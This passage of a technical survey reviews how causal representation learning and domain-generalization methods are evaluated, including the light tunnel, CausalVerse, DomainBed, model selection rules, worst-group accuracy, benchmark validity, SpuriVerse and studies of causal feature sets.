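Gamella and colleagues tested three methods on a real optical system. Their light tunnel has a lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarizers between them. A computer sets the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs (R, G and B) and the angles of the polarizers (θ₁ and θ₂). These five inputs are the hidden variables that a method must recover from the camera's images and, in one test, from sensor readings.

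Pixel brightness is roughly proportional to the LED settings until the image is overexposed. The polarizers multiply the light by a factor that depends on cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), so they let through the most light when aligned, about half as much at 45 degrees and almost none at 90. The dimming depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the polarizer frames show each angle separately. A network trained with the true inputs as labels reliably predicted all five inputs from new images, so the images contain the necessary information.

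Gamella and colleagues also built a simulated copy. A small neural network generated its images, and equations generated its sensor readings. The copy had no noise, so the same inputs always produced the same outputs. They chose one method from each of three families and collected data to suit each method's assumptions about the hidden variables, so only the real mixing process was outside their control.

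The *contrastive method* uses interventions on single variables. It received 10,000 images from each of six environments, one without interventions and five in which the average value of one input shifted. The *time-series method*, CITRIS, received 100,000 consecutive steps and a record of which input an intervention had changed at each step. It assigns a group of learned variables to each input, so its scores compare how well each group predicts its assigned input and the other inputs.

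| Method and score | Perfect result | Real data | Simulated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: MCC | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: SHD | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² for the matching input | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: largest R² for a mismatch | near 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method worked fairly well on the copy but failed on the real images. Its SHD of 2.0 on the copy corresponds to one wrong arrow, because Gamella and colleagues kept as many learned arrows as the true graph has. On the real images, it got 3.8 arrows wrong on average and produced very different graphs from five random starting points. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise, perhaps because it has to detect the effect of each intervention among the hidden variables.

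That explanation is plausible. An early version of Yao and colleagues' paper says that theorems for noiseless mixing extend easily to noise that is added to the image and independent of the hidden variables. The tunnel's noise is different because its relative strength depends on the polarizer angles. But the simulated images may also lack other details of the real ones, so adding realistic noise to them would test the explanation more directly.

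The *multiview method* received four views: the images, a set of light and current sensors that depend only on the LED colours, and one sensor for each polarizer angle. Gamella and colleagues specified which learned variables each pair of views should share. The method recovered the three colours from the images and the light sensors, even though different colours can give similar readings on those sensors, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

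The image encoder failed to find the angles, which should have been easier. The angle sensors report them almost exactly, and the sensors' encoders learned to pass the readings through. A supervised network with the same architecture could find the angles in the images, so the problem was in the training objective or the optimisation, not the size of the network. Results were similar on the simulated copy, so noise does not explain the failure.

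The failures on the copy also point to a reproducibility problem. Few methods had public, well-documented code, which limited the choice. The developers of two methods helped to get their code working. Gamella and colleagues first repeated the original synthetic experiments, then searched over many training settings, and still found that preprocessing and network design could change the results drastically. The contrastive method, for example, failed in early trials whenever the noise in the hidden variables had a nonzero mean.

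Gamella and colleagues argue that only failure on this test is truly informative, because a method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on more complicated ones, while a method that succeeds may still fail elsewhere. This seems right for a method used as published, but failure is weaker evidence about the theory behind it. They cannot rule out that a different architecture or more data would make CITRIS or the multiview method succeed, and they tested only one method from each family.

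Two later papers use the tunnel for an easier problem, where the algorithm receives measured variables instead of images. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) tests prediction in a new environment. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) looks for the five causes of an infrared reading among 11 measured variables. The paper's own methods did well, but a neural method called FAIR found none of the five causes, possibly because of optimisation problems. Some of the difficulty therefore remains even when the variables are given.

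### Simulated scenes in CausalVerse

*CausalVerse*, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, uses realistic computer graphics instead of a physical device. It contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos from 24 scenes in four areas: people in rooms, physical processes, robots handling objects, and traffic. Scenes have between 3 and more than 100 hidden variables, such as an object's mass, position or speed. The simulator records all of them, and users can change the causal graph.

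The main image test used three physical scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light refracting. These are the average scores:

| Method | What it relies on | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | The true variables as labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | Differences between domains | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | Comparisons between examples | 0.43 | 0.97 |
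| Multiview | Variables shared between views | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | Few links between hidden variables | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The supervised result shows that the network can represent the answer. Most of the other methods kept the information, as their high R² shows, but did not separate it into individual variables. For the multiview and contrastive methods, this is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only the recovery of blocks of variables. But a high R² is weak evidence of success, because a network could achieve one by compressing the image without separating anything. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), which uses two CausalVerse scenes, reports a similar gap for contrastive learning, with a score of 0.36 for separating the variables and an R² of 0.92.

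Videos were harder. Chen and colleagues tested five time-series methods on videos of falling objects and a robot. No method had an MCC above 0.26, and R² was between 0.49 and 0.65. They suggest the falling objects were difficult partly because they take up little of the picture.

These tests were deliberately run without regard to whether the methods' assumptions held. Sufficient Change needs 2n + 1 domains if n variables change between them, so the four available domains would be enough for only one changing variable. When Chen and colleagues generated a version of the spring scene with enough domains, the MCC clearly improved. This supports the theory and shows how much the method depends on a condition users may be unable to meet.

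Wrong environment labels lowered scores more than missing ones did. In the scenes with people, training on a single room slightly lowered the scores of Sufficient Change. With incorrect room labels, its R² fell to −6.77, which means the variance of its errors was almost eight times that of the variables it was predicting.

### From known variables to unknown ones

Methods often score much higher in the papers that introduce them. *TRACE* (2026) reports an MCC of 0.970 on images of a simulated cart balancing a pole, counting only the cart's position and the pole's angle. The paper generated five domains in which its own method's conditions held and those of a rival failed. This is a legitimate test of a theorem, but it leaves open whether the conditions hold anywhere else. Every type of test has a gap of this kind:

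| Test | What researchers know | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data made to fit the theorem | Variables, graph and mixing function | Whether real data meet the assumptions |
| Rendered scenes such as CausalVerse | Variables and graph | Sensor noise, and causal structures that nobody designed |
| Light tunnel | Variables and graph | Natural causal structures, because researchers chose how the inputs depend on each other, and more complex systems |

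Combining the tests would still not show whether success carries over to data whose variables nobody knows, which is the largest gap. One reason is that the evaluations often use information about the true variables and the arrows between them, which a hospital with a collection of X-rays would not have. Gamella and colleagues used the true number of arrows to decide which ones the contrastive method had found, and told the multiview method which variables to share. The original version of CITRIS used the true variables to choose between trained models, a step that Gamella and colleagues left out as unrealistic. For representations with too many variables, CausalVerse has a version of MCC that keeps only the learned variables that best match the true ones.

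The right answer may also be unclear. In Joshi and colleagues' circuit, temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage. The four variables therefore have only two degrees of freedom, and temperature and current alone describe the circuit as validly as all four. Which description is better depends on its use. Similarly, a method could describe a lung by its volume, its outline or the position of each rib, and some reasonable answers would count as wrong in a test that accepts only one list of variables.

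Papers that use real data therefore usually measure something else. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) reports an MCC of about 0.95 on synthetic data but judges its results on real data by how well they forecast. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) studies cells but tests recovery of the true variables on rendered three-dimensional objects. Success with the objects supports the mathematics, but the variables inside a cell may violate assumptions that the objects satisfy. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* proposes T-MEX, a score that tests a representation's causal validity in other ways.

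A good fit to the real data would not reveal such a violation. In Ong and colleagues' example, the model without the causal arrow reproduces every image as well as the correct model does. Their predictions differ when an intervention fixes the second variable. In the correct model, that variable is s₂, which then stops depending on s₁. In the other model, it is only the noise n, so the s₂ visible in the images still changes with s₁. Choosing between the models would require carrying out the intervention and knowing which hidden variable it changed.

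## Choosing a model and scoring it on held-out domains and groups

For every training method so far, a search over penalty weights, random seeds and stopping times produces many candidate networks, and researchers must choose one to use. When they know the true variables, they can compare each candidate with them. Otherwise, they usually compare accuracies, first to choose a model and then to report how well it works on held-out domains or groups.

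### Three rules for choosing a model

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that choosing these settings is itself a learning problem, so it needs an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. They consider a method incomplete if it comes without a rule for making the choice. They describe three rules that researchers often use without saying which:

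- *Pooled validation*: Set aside part of each training domain, combine these parts, and keep the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
- *Leave one domain out*: For each candidate setting, train several models, each without one of the training domains, and score each model on the domain it missed. Then retrain on all the training domains with the setting that had the best average. This assumes that training and test domains come from the same population of domains.
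- *Validation on the test domain*: Keep the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the test domain. This assumes access to data that nobody would have before using the model there.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report results from validation on the test domain for reference, but they do not consider it a valid way to compare methods. To limit the advantage of using test labels, they allow each method only 20 candidates and always use the final checkpoint. The result can still be too optimistic because selection uses test labels, or too pessimistic because the search is small.

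### Why pooled validation chooses colour

In Colored MNIST's pooled training data, colour matches the label 85% of the time and the digit matches it 75% of the time. Validation data from the same domains have the same proportions, so selecting a model on pooled validation data favours a network that uses colour. A larger validation set would only make that choice more certain.

The table shows Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results on the domain where the colour correlation is reversed:

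| Selection rule | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Leave one domain out | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Validation on the test domain | 30.0% | 65.2% |

A network that used only colour would score 10%. As in the original IRM experiments, picking out a network that relied mainly on the digit required labelled test data.

Leaving one domain out does not help here because colour predicts well in both training domains. A colour rule learned in either one scores 80% or 90% in the other. Leaving one domain out also gives little evidence about which IRM penalty weight would work when training on both domains, because each trial run trains on only one and the penalty has no second domain to compare it with.

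The same selection rule fails differently when the test domain is the one where colour matches the label 90% of the time. In the two training domains, colour then matches the label 80% and 10% of the time. A colour rule learned in one averages 15% accuracy in the other, while a network that has learned nothing scores 50%. The selection rule therefore favours settings under which the network barely learns. This probably explains why ERM scored 46.0% on that domain, compared with 72.7% under pooled validation.

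Averaging over test domains can hide these failures. With pooled validation, ERM's 52.0% average on Colored MNIST combined two scores near 73% with one of 10%. The choice of domains also matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain. The worst domain's score stayed far below the typical one when colour matched the label 70% of the time in the new domain, but the gap nearly closed when colour matched it 20% of the time. In the 20% case, holding out the reversed domain leaves training data in which colour matches the label only 63% of the time, so the digit is the better predictor and even ERM's objective favours using it.

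### DomainBed

To compare methods fairly, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software testbed that gives every method the same networks, data splits and search budget. Its first release contained nine algorithms and seven image datasets. They held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random settings per algorithm, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

| Average accuracy over seven datasets | ERM | IRM | Best algorithm |
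|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Validation on the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% (MMD) |

CORAL and MMD both make the distribution of features similar across domains. No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point on average under any selection rule. IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where it scored 70.2% and ERM scored 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points less than ERM.

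ERM also beat the best previously published results on four datasets, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, for example. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, careful tuning and strong *data augmentation* (training on altered copies of the images). They note that the older methods might improve with the same techniques.

Data augmentation complicates the conclusion that ordinary training (ERM) is enough. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features, since a network trained on randomly recoloured pictures learns to rely less on colour. Outside the MNIST datasets, they randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images and turned 10% of them grey. Their ERM results therefore depend partly on human judgement about which features should not matter. They used no augmentation on Colored MNIST, where colour is known to be spurious and removing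 it would have defeated the purpose of the test.

### How the comparison stands now

Later comparisons have not overturned DomainBed's 2020 result. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) describes ERM as often the most accurate method on popular benchmarks. In the 2025 and 2026 PACS results from earlier sections, ERM was within a point of the invariant methods when researchers trained the whole network.

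Benchmark scores have risen considerably, largely because researchers now start from networks pretrained on huge collections of images. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) asked whether the methods for adapting these networks have improved too. They split test images by whether the pretrained model already associated them well with the right label. All the methods did poorly on the images it did not associate well, and newer methods did no better on those than older ones.

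Special methods have an advantage on some datasets. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these methods work best when the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly, as in Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The shifts in most DomainBed datasets are subtler and involve many features at once. This explanation of past results is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure their conditions on the DomainBed datasets.

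### Pretraining as a source of test information

A pretrained network may have seen images much like those in the test domain. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, looked for signs of this by comparing networks in which only the last layer was trained, which relied heavily on the pretrained features, with networks trained in full, which could learn more from the training domains. The first three rows below use a network pretrained with labels on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The last row uses MoCo-v2, which pretrains on images without labels.

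| Test images | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| PACS photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| OfficeHome, average | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| OfficeHome, average, MoCo-v2 | 43.4% | 57.3% |

Training on the other domains did not raise accuracy on photographs, which resemble ImageNet, but raised it by 31 points on sketches, which do not. Yu and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on photographs comes mostly from pretraining. They recommend training from scratch or pretraining without labels, because training only the last layer no longer had an advantage after pretraining without labels.

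The evidence of leakage is good for photographs, but the evidence for the remedy is less clear. MoCo-v2's features may be harder for a single layer to use, which would lower the score in the left column even if leakage had not decreased. Yu and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that training a whole network can distort good pretrained features, so training only the last layer can do better even when the pretraining and test images don't overlap.

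Either way, a high score on a held-out domain does not show that the invariance penalty found the causal features, since they may have come from pretraining. Yu and colleagues' new comparison of ten algorithms shows how much the starting point matters:

| Average accuracy over five datasets | ERM | IRM | Fishr | RSC | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pretraining (old results) | 69.6% | 67.5% | 70.2% | 69.0% | 72.9% |
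| MoCo-v2 | 65.7% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% | 69.0% |
| MoCo-v3, with a vision transformer | 71.8% | 71.6% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 73.8% |

Fishr, which encourages a form of invariance across domains, fell from third place to eighth with MoCo-v2, while RSC rose from seventh to second. The old results came from several papers with different search procedures, which may explain some of this movement. SWAD came first every time, so the most consistent improvement over ERM in this comparison came from a general training technique that is not designed to identify causal features. SWAD looks for solutions where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the error.

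Yu and colleagues also warn that researchers who use pooled validation may already have narrowed the range of settings after seeing test results. They recommend choosing one model for several test domains, because tuning for several is harder than tuning for one. On one half of NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts, choosing by test accuracy gained 1.26 points over pooled validation with one test domain and 0.72 with three. Some reduction in this gain is inevitable, because one setting for all three domains cannot beat the best setting for each.

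### Worst-group accuracy

In many datasets, the spurious correlation differs between groups of examples within one domain. Waterbirds has four groups, because each of the two kinds of bird appears on both land and water. Suppose that 95% of the birds of each kind appear on their usual background. One classifier looks only at the background, and another looks at the bird and is right 90% of the time in every group:

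| Group | Share of each kind of bird | Background classifier | Bird classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 95% | 100% | 90% |
| Unusual background | 5% | 0% | 90% |
| Average accuracy | | 95% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 90% |

A classifier that relies on the background can have high average accuracy but low worst-group accuracy, so choosing a model by average validation accuracy can undo the benefit of a good training method. Yu and colleagues point to evidence that the choice of selection metric makes a large difference in practice. They also argue that methods which claim to need no group labels should not be tuned by worst-group accuracy.

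The measure covers only the attribute someone chose to label. Suppose most waterbird pictures also carry a photographer's watermark, on land and water alike. A model that relied on the watermark could score well in all four groups. The estimate is also noisy when the smallest group has few examples. With 100 test examples and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, and taking the minimum over several groups tends to select one that scored low by chance.

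Group labels can also correlate with other differences between images. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) examined four image benchmarks that compare how models treat men and women. Colour, objects and background each predicted a person's gender well above chance in all four. A gap in a model's accuracy between men and women may therefore come partly from these other differences.

### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

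*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. Methods that did well on Waterbirds tended to do badly on NICO++. DFR, which retrains only the last layer, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. The benchmarks may be measuring different things, so averaging the two scores would not show which method to use.

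Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark of spurious correlations:

- *ERM failure*: A model trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- *Discriminative power*: Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies. They measure this by the standard deviation across methods.
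- *Convergent validity*: The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones.

The last criterion requires a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues use a statistic, K, for how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one network with ERM and another with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group, which makes the spurious feature less useful. K compares how well the two explain the labels in the worst test group:

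K = log [ P(labels | images, reweighted model) / P(labels | images, ERM model) ].

If the reweighted model gives an image's correct label a probability of 0.8 and the ERM model gives it 0.4, the log ratio for that image is log 2, or about 0.69. A high K means that discouraging use of the spurious feature helps a lot. If K is near zero, the worst group is hard for some other reason, or is not especially hard.

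Counting how often the feature and the label occur together would miss this. In Colored MNIST, a network that receives grey images cannot use colour, however strongly colour correlates with the label. K also depends on how easily the model can learn each feature. In Waterbirds, K fell when Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds and rose when they added noise to the birds.

The table gives their results for seven benchmarks. In the last column, a higher number means agreement with other benchmarks falls more steeply as the difference in K grows.

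| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups, ERM | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

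NICO++ has a K of −0.47, which helps explain why methods rank so differently on it than on Waterbirds. Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG, a test of image backgrounds, fails all three criteria. MultiNLI, which tests whether models can tell if one sentence contradicts or follows from another, fails only convergent validity, as does Animals vs. Plants.

Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a check, with groups defined by continent, because a network can hardly tell the continent from these pictures. They report that it still passes the first two criteria. So unequal accuracy across groups is not enough to show that a spurious feature is responsible. The boundary between passing and failing is also a matter of judgement, since a spread across methods of 2.96 counts as a pass and 2.16 as a failure.

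The case against MultiNLI is weaker because its convergent validity appears to have been assessed largely against image benchmarks, and Bell and colleagues say that K is not comparable between the image network and the language model they used.

### Choosing a method from the most similar benchmark

For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues advise calculating K, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that did best on it. They tested this advice on eight datasets, treating each as new, and compared it with using the same method for every dataset. That method was either GroupDRO, which gives more weight to groups with high error and did best on average over all benchmarks, or ReSample, which draws examples from small groups more often and did best over the valid ones.

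| Worst-group accuracy | Best over all benchmarks | Best over valid benchmarks | Best on closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |

Choosing by the closest benchmark gave the best or joint best result on five of the eight datasets. Averaged over all eight, however, it scored 0.3 points more than GroupDRO and 0.5 points less than ReSample. The main reason the average wasn't higher is MetaShift, a set of cat and dog pictures with a K of 0.18, whose closest valid benchmark was Colored MNIST, not very close at 0.80. For Waterbirds, the closest was Citybirds, a copy that Bell and colleagues had made with different backgrounds, so success there was almost guaranteed.

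The advice therefore seems reasonable when a truly similar benchmark exists. Otherwise, methods that simply rebalance the data are safer, and Bell and colleagues found several that did consistently well. A low K can also be a sign that a different remedy is needed. Models do worse on some regions in Dollar Street, a dataset of household objects from around the world, but its K is low, so methods for removing spurious correlations may not address the main problem there.

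Calculating K requires group labels, so someone must already have named the spurious attribute. It cannot reveal an unknown one.

### When a held-out domain can stand in for a causal test

Even with a good selection rule and no leakage, a high score in a new domain may come from spurious features that still predict the label there. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) gives a condition under which accuracy in a new domain is a reliable substitute for a causal test. The correlation between the spurious features and the label must reverse in that domain or become weak enough relative to the noise.

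Colored MNIST shows what "enough" means. Consider three simple models. One always follows the digit, one always follows colour, and one follows each for a random half of the images. Their accuracies are:

| How often colour matches the label | Digit only | Half and half | Colour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains, 85% | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| New domain, 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 80% |
| New domain, 60% | 75% | 67.5% | 60% |
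| New domain, 10% | 75% | 42.5% | 10% |

If colour matches the label 80% of the time in the new domain, its correlation with the label has weakened, but models that use colour more still score higher. Choosing the highest-scoring model would therefore select one that relies on colour. The order changes only when the matching rate falls below 75%, the accuracy of predicting from the digit alone.

In the 80% case, models that are more accurate in the training domains are also more accurate in the new domain, a pattern researchers call *accuracy on the line*. To test for it, they train many models and plot one accuracy against the other, usually after a transformation that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The pattern holds if the points lie close to a rising line.

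Salaudeen and colleagues argue that this pattern reflects a fault in the benchmarks, though many researchers have taken it as evidence that spurious correlations rarely do harm in practice. In their full 2025 paper, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a change of domain to reveal reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they audit show the pattern, so they call those datasets misspecified for revealing such reliance. The audit covered datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025).

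DomainBed's results don't settle whether causal methods work, because a method that correctly discards spurious features will lose accuracy if those features remain useful in the test domain. In that case, ERM should score higher. A benchmark of this kind is still a fair test of accuracy under the changes it contains, and a hospital that expects only similar changes may reasonably prefer the more accurate model.

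The pattern also depends on which models are in the plot. If they range from very weak to very strong, the stronger models can have higher accuracy on both measures even when a spurious feature does some harm. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) addresses a related problem in comparing language models on several out-of-domain tests. It removes the part of each score that in-domain accuracy predicts, then correlates what remains.

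Salaudeen and colleagues recommend designing better tests by looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can suddenly change who comes to a hospital. Researchers can also create the change themselves, as *SpurAudio* (2026) does to test models that learn to classify sounds from one or five examples per class. Accuracy fell when test clips had unfamiliar combinations of sound and background. It fell further when test clips of one class more often shared backgrounds with the examples of another class, so that the background pointed to the wrong answer.

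Meeting the condition gives only limited evidence. A model that does well after the correlation between colour and label reverses does not depend much on colour, but it may depend on another spurious feature whose correlation with the label did not change.

### Reversals hidden in an average

A test domain can show accuracy on the line overall while containing many examples for which the relation is reversed. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find them:

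1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same training domains.
2. Record which model classifies which test example correctly.
3. Search for a subset of a given size on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with accuracy in the training domains.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

They applied this to Beery and colleagues' camera-trap images, holding out one location. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.89 across the whole test location, but −0.77 on a selected subset of about 1,000 images. Images in this subset more often showed a partly hidden animal or came from an infrared camera. The remaining images tended to resemble the training data, such as a daylight picture with a bobcat in the centre.

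The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

| Dataset | Test examples | Examples in the subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. The subsets found by the search are therefore not just random samples or the hardest cases. The X-ray result also held when the models used for searching and checking had different kinds of architecture, though the correlation was weaker.

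A negative correlation gives the direction of the relation but not its size, so a subset can have a correlation of −0.6 even if the best models score only slightly below the worst. Labelling differences could also cause a negative correlation. If the test hospital had labelled some images wrongly, a better model would more often be marked wrong on them for giving the true answer. Checking on new models would not reveal this, because they would be scored against the same labels.

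The X-ray subset differs from the full set in medically meaningful ways. The task was to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and the share without one was almost the same in both (39% and 38%). But one category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. Support devices, which include chest drains, also appeared at a different rate in the subset. These differences suggest where to look for spurious features, but they do not show that the models used any.

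### SpuriVerse and vision-language models

Most of these tests assume a model trained for one task on known data. Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, learn from enormous collections that nobody has fully labelled. Salaudeen and colleagues found that their selected subsets did not reverse the relation for these models, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn that this does not show robustness, because the models' training data may have included both the training and test domains, or neither.

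Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from the errors of a vision-language model, GPT-4o, instead of a list of spurious features. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 questions from existing benchmarks wrong. It attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious feature, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For example, an umbrella might lead a model to say that the weather is rainy even though the sun is visible.

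For each case, they generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept a case if at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse with the feature present. This left 124 cases, each with one original image and ten synthetic ones that contain the feature.

| Accuracy | Original images | Synthetic images with the feature | Other benchmark questions |
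|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

None of the 15 models tested beat random guessing on the original images. This result exaggerates the problem, because GPT-4o had already got every one of those images wrong, and other models tend to make similar mistakes on hard questions whether or not a spurious feature is the cause. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores do not describe current ones.

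The synthetic images are better evidence, though selection affects them too. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each image correctly with or without the feature, a gap of 30 points or more in the right direction would occur in about 13% of cases. With three independent models, a case would have about a 35% chance of passing. Of the cases that reviewers accepted, 64% passed, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The comparison with other benchmark questions is less useful, because those questions may be easier. Accuracy on new images of the same scenes without the feature would be a better baseline.

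Warning the models about spurious features helped. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images rose from 16.1% to 41.9% when the prompt told it to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them. Further training helped more, as Yang and colleagues found with two smaller models. They trained on the synthetic images for some spurious correlations and tested on others:

| Accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Original images, new correlations | Other benchmark questions |
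|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Trained on synthetic images | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Trained on synthetic images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Yang and colleagues interpret the gain as a general ability to ignore misleading features and use the whole scene. They attribute the loss on ordinary questions to the model's earlier reliance on shortcuts. A simpler explanation may be that the model learned to avoid obvious answers, since the most obvious answer is wrong in every synthetic training image. This would improve accuracy on new spurious correlations but lower it on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Testing the trained model on matched images with and without the misleading feature would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a model that ignored the feature would do equally well on both.

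## Whether predictors built on causal features transfer better

A high score in a new domain is evidence that a model learned causal features only if causal features transfer better. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this premise in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They used tabular data, where each column is a named feature such as age or education, so they could select the causal features by hand instead of relying on a network to find them.

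### Sorting the features

The study covers 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, Nastl and Hardt used published research and expert advice to define three sets of features, each containing the one before:

- *Causal*: the feature almost certainly affects the label, and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature.
- *Arguably causal*: this set adds features that affect the label but may also respond to it, and features that plausibly affect it.
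- *All*: every feature in the dataset.

In the diabetes task, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Diet and obesity are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change how people eat and treatment can change their weight. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal, since they are effects of diabetes.

| Task | Held-out domain | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
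|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income | New England | 4 | 15 | 23 |
| Unemployment | People without a high-school diploma | 11 | 21 | 26 |
| Voting in a presidential election | The US South | 8 | 36 | 54 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 5 | 1,445 | 7,491 |

This use of "causal" is narrower than in earlier sections, where a stable effect of the label, such as a symptom, also counts as a causal feature. The study therefore tests whether predictors built on a label's *causes* transfer better than predictors built on every feature that predicts it.

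For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained up to 23 algorithms with 50 settings each. They chose the setting by pooled validation, then measured accuracy in the held-out domain.

### All features won in every task

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy both in and out of domain, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features also beat those restricted to causal features in all 16. In seven tasks, the models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the more common label.

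In seven tasks, accuracy also fell significantly less between domains for predictors using all features than for those using only causal features. The causal features had the smaller drop only in predicting death in hospital, where the model simply predicted the majority label.

Much of the causal set's disadvantage probably comes from missing causes. The causal set for income contains age, sex, race and birthplace but leaves out education and occupation, which are only arguably causal because income can also influence them. Comparing the arguably causal set with all features is therefore a better test of whether non-causal features do harm. The accuracy drop was indistinguishable between those two sets in 15 of the 16 tasks, so the extra features did no visible harm.

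In the five tasks with anti-causal features, those features alone predicted no better than a constant answer in the training domains, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five. One likely reason is that a predicted label changes only when its probability crosses 50%. If 13% of people have diabetes, heart disease might raise a person's probability of having it to 30%. That isn't enough to change the prediction by itself, but it can be for someone who has other risk factors.

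### Causal algorithms did not help

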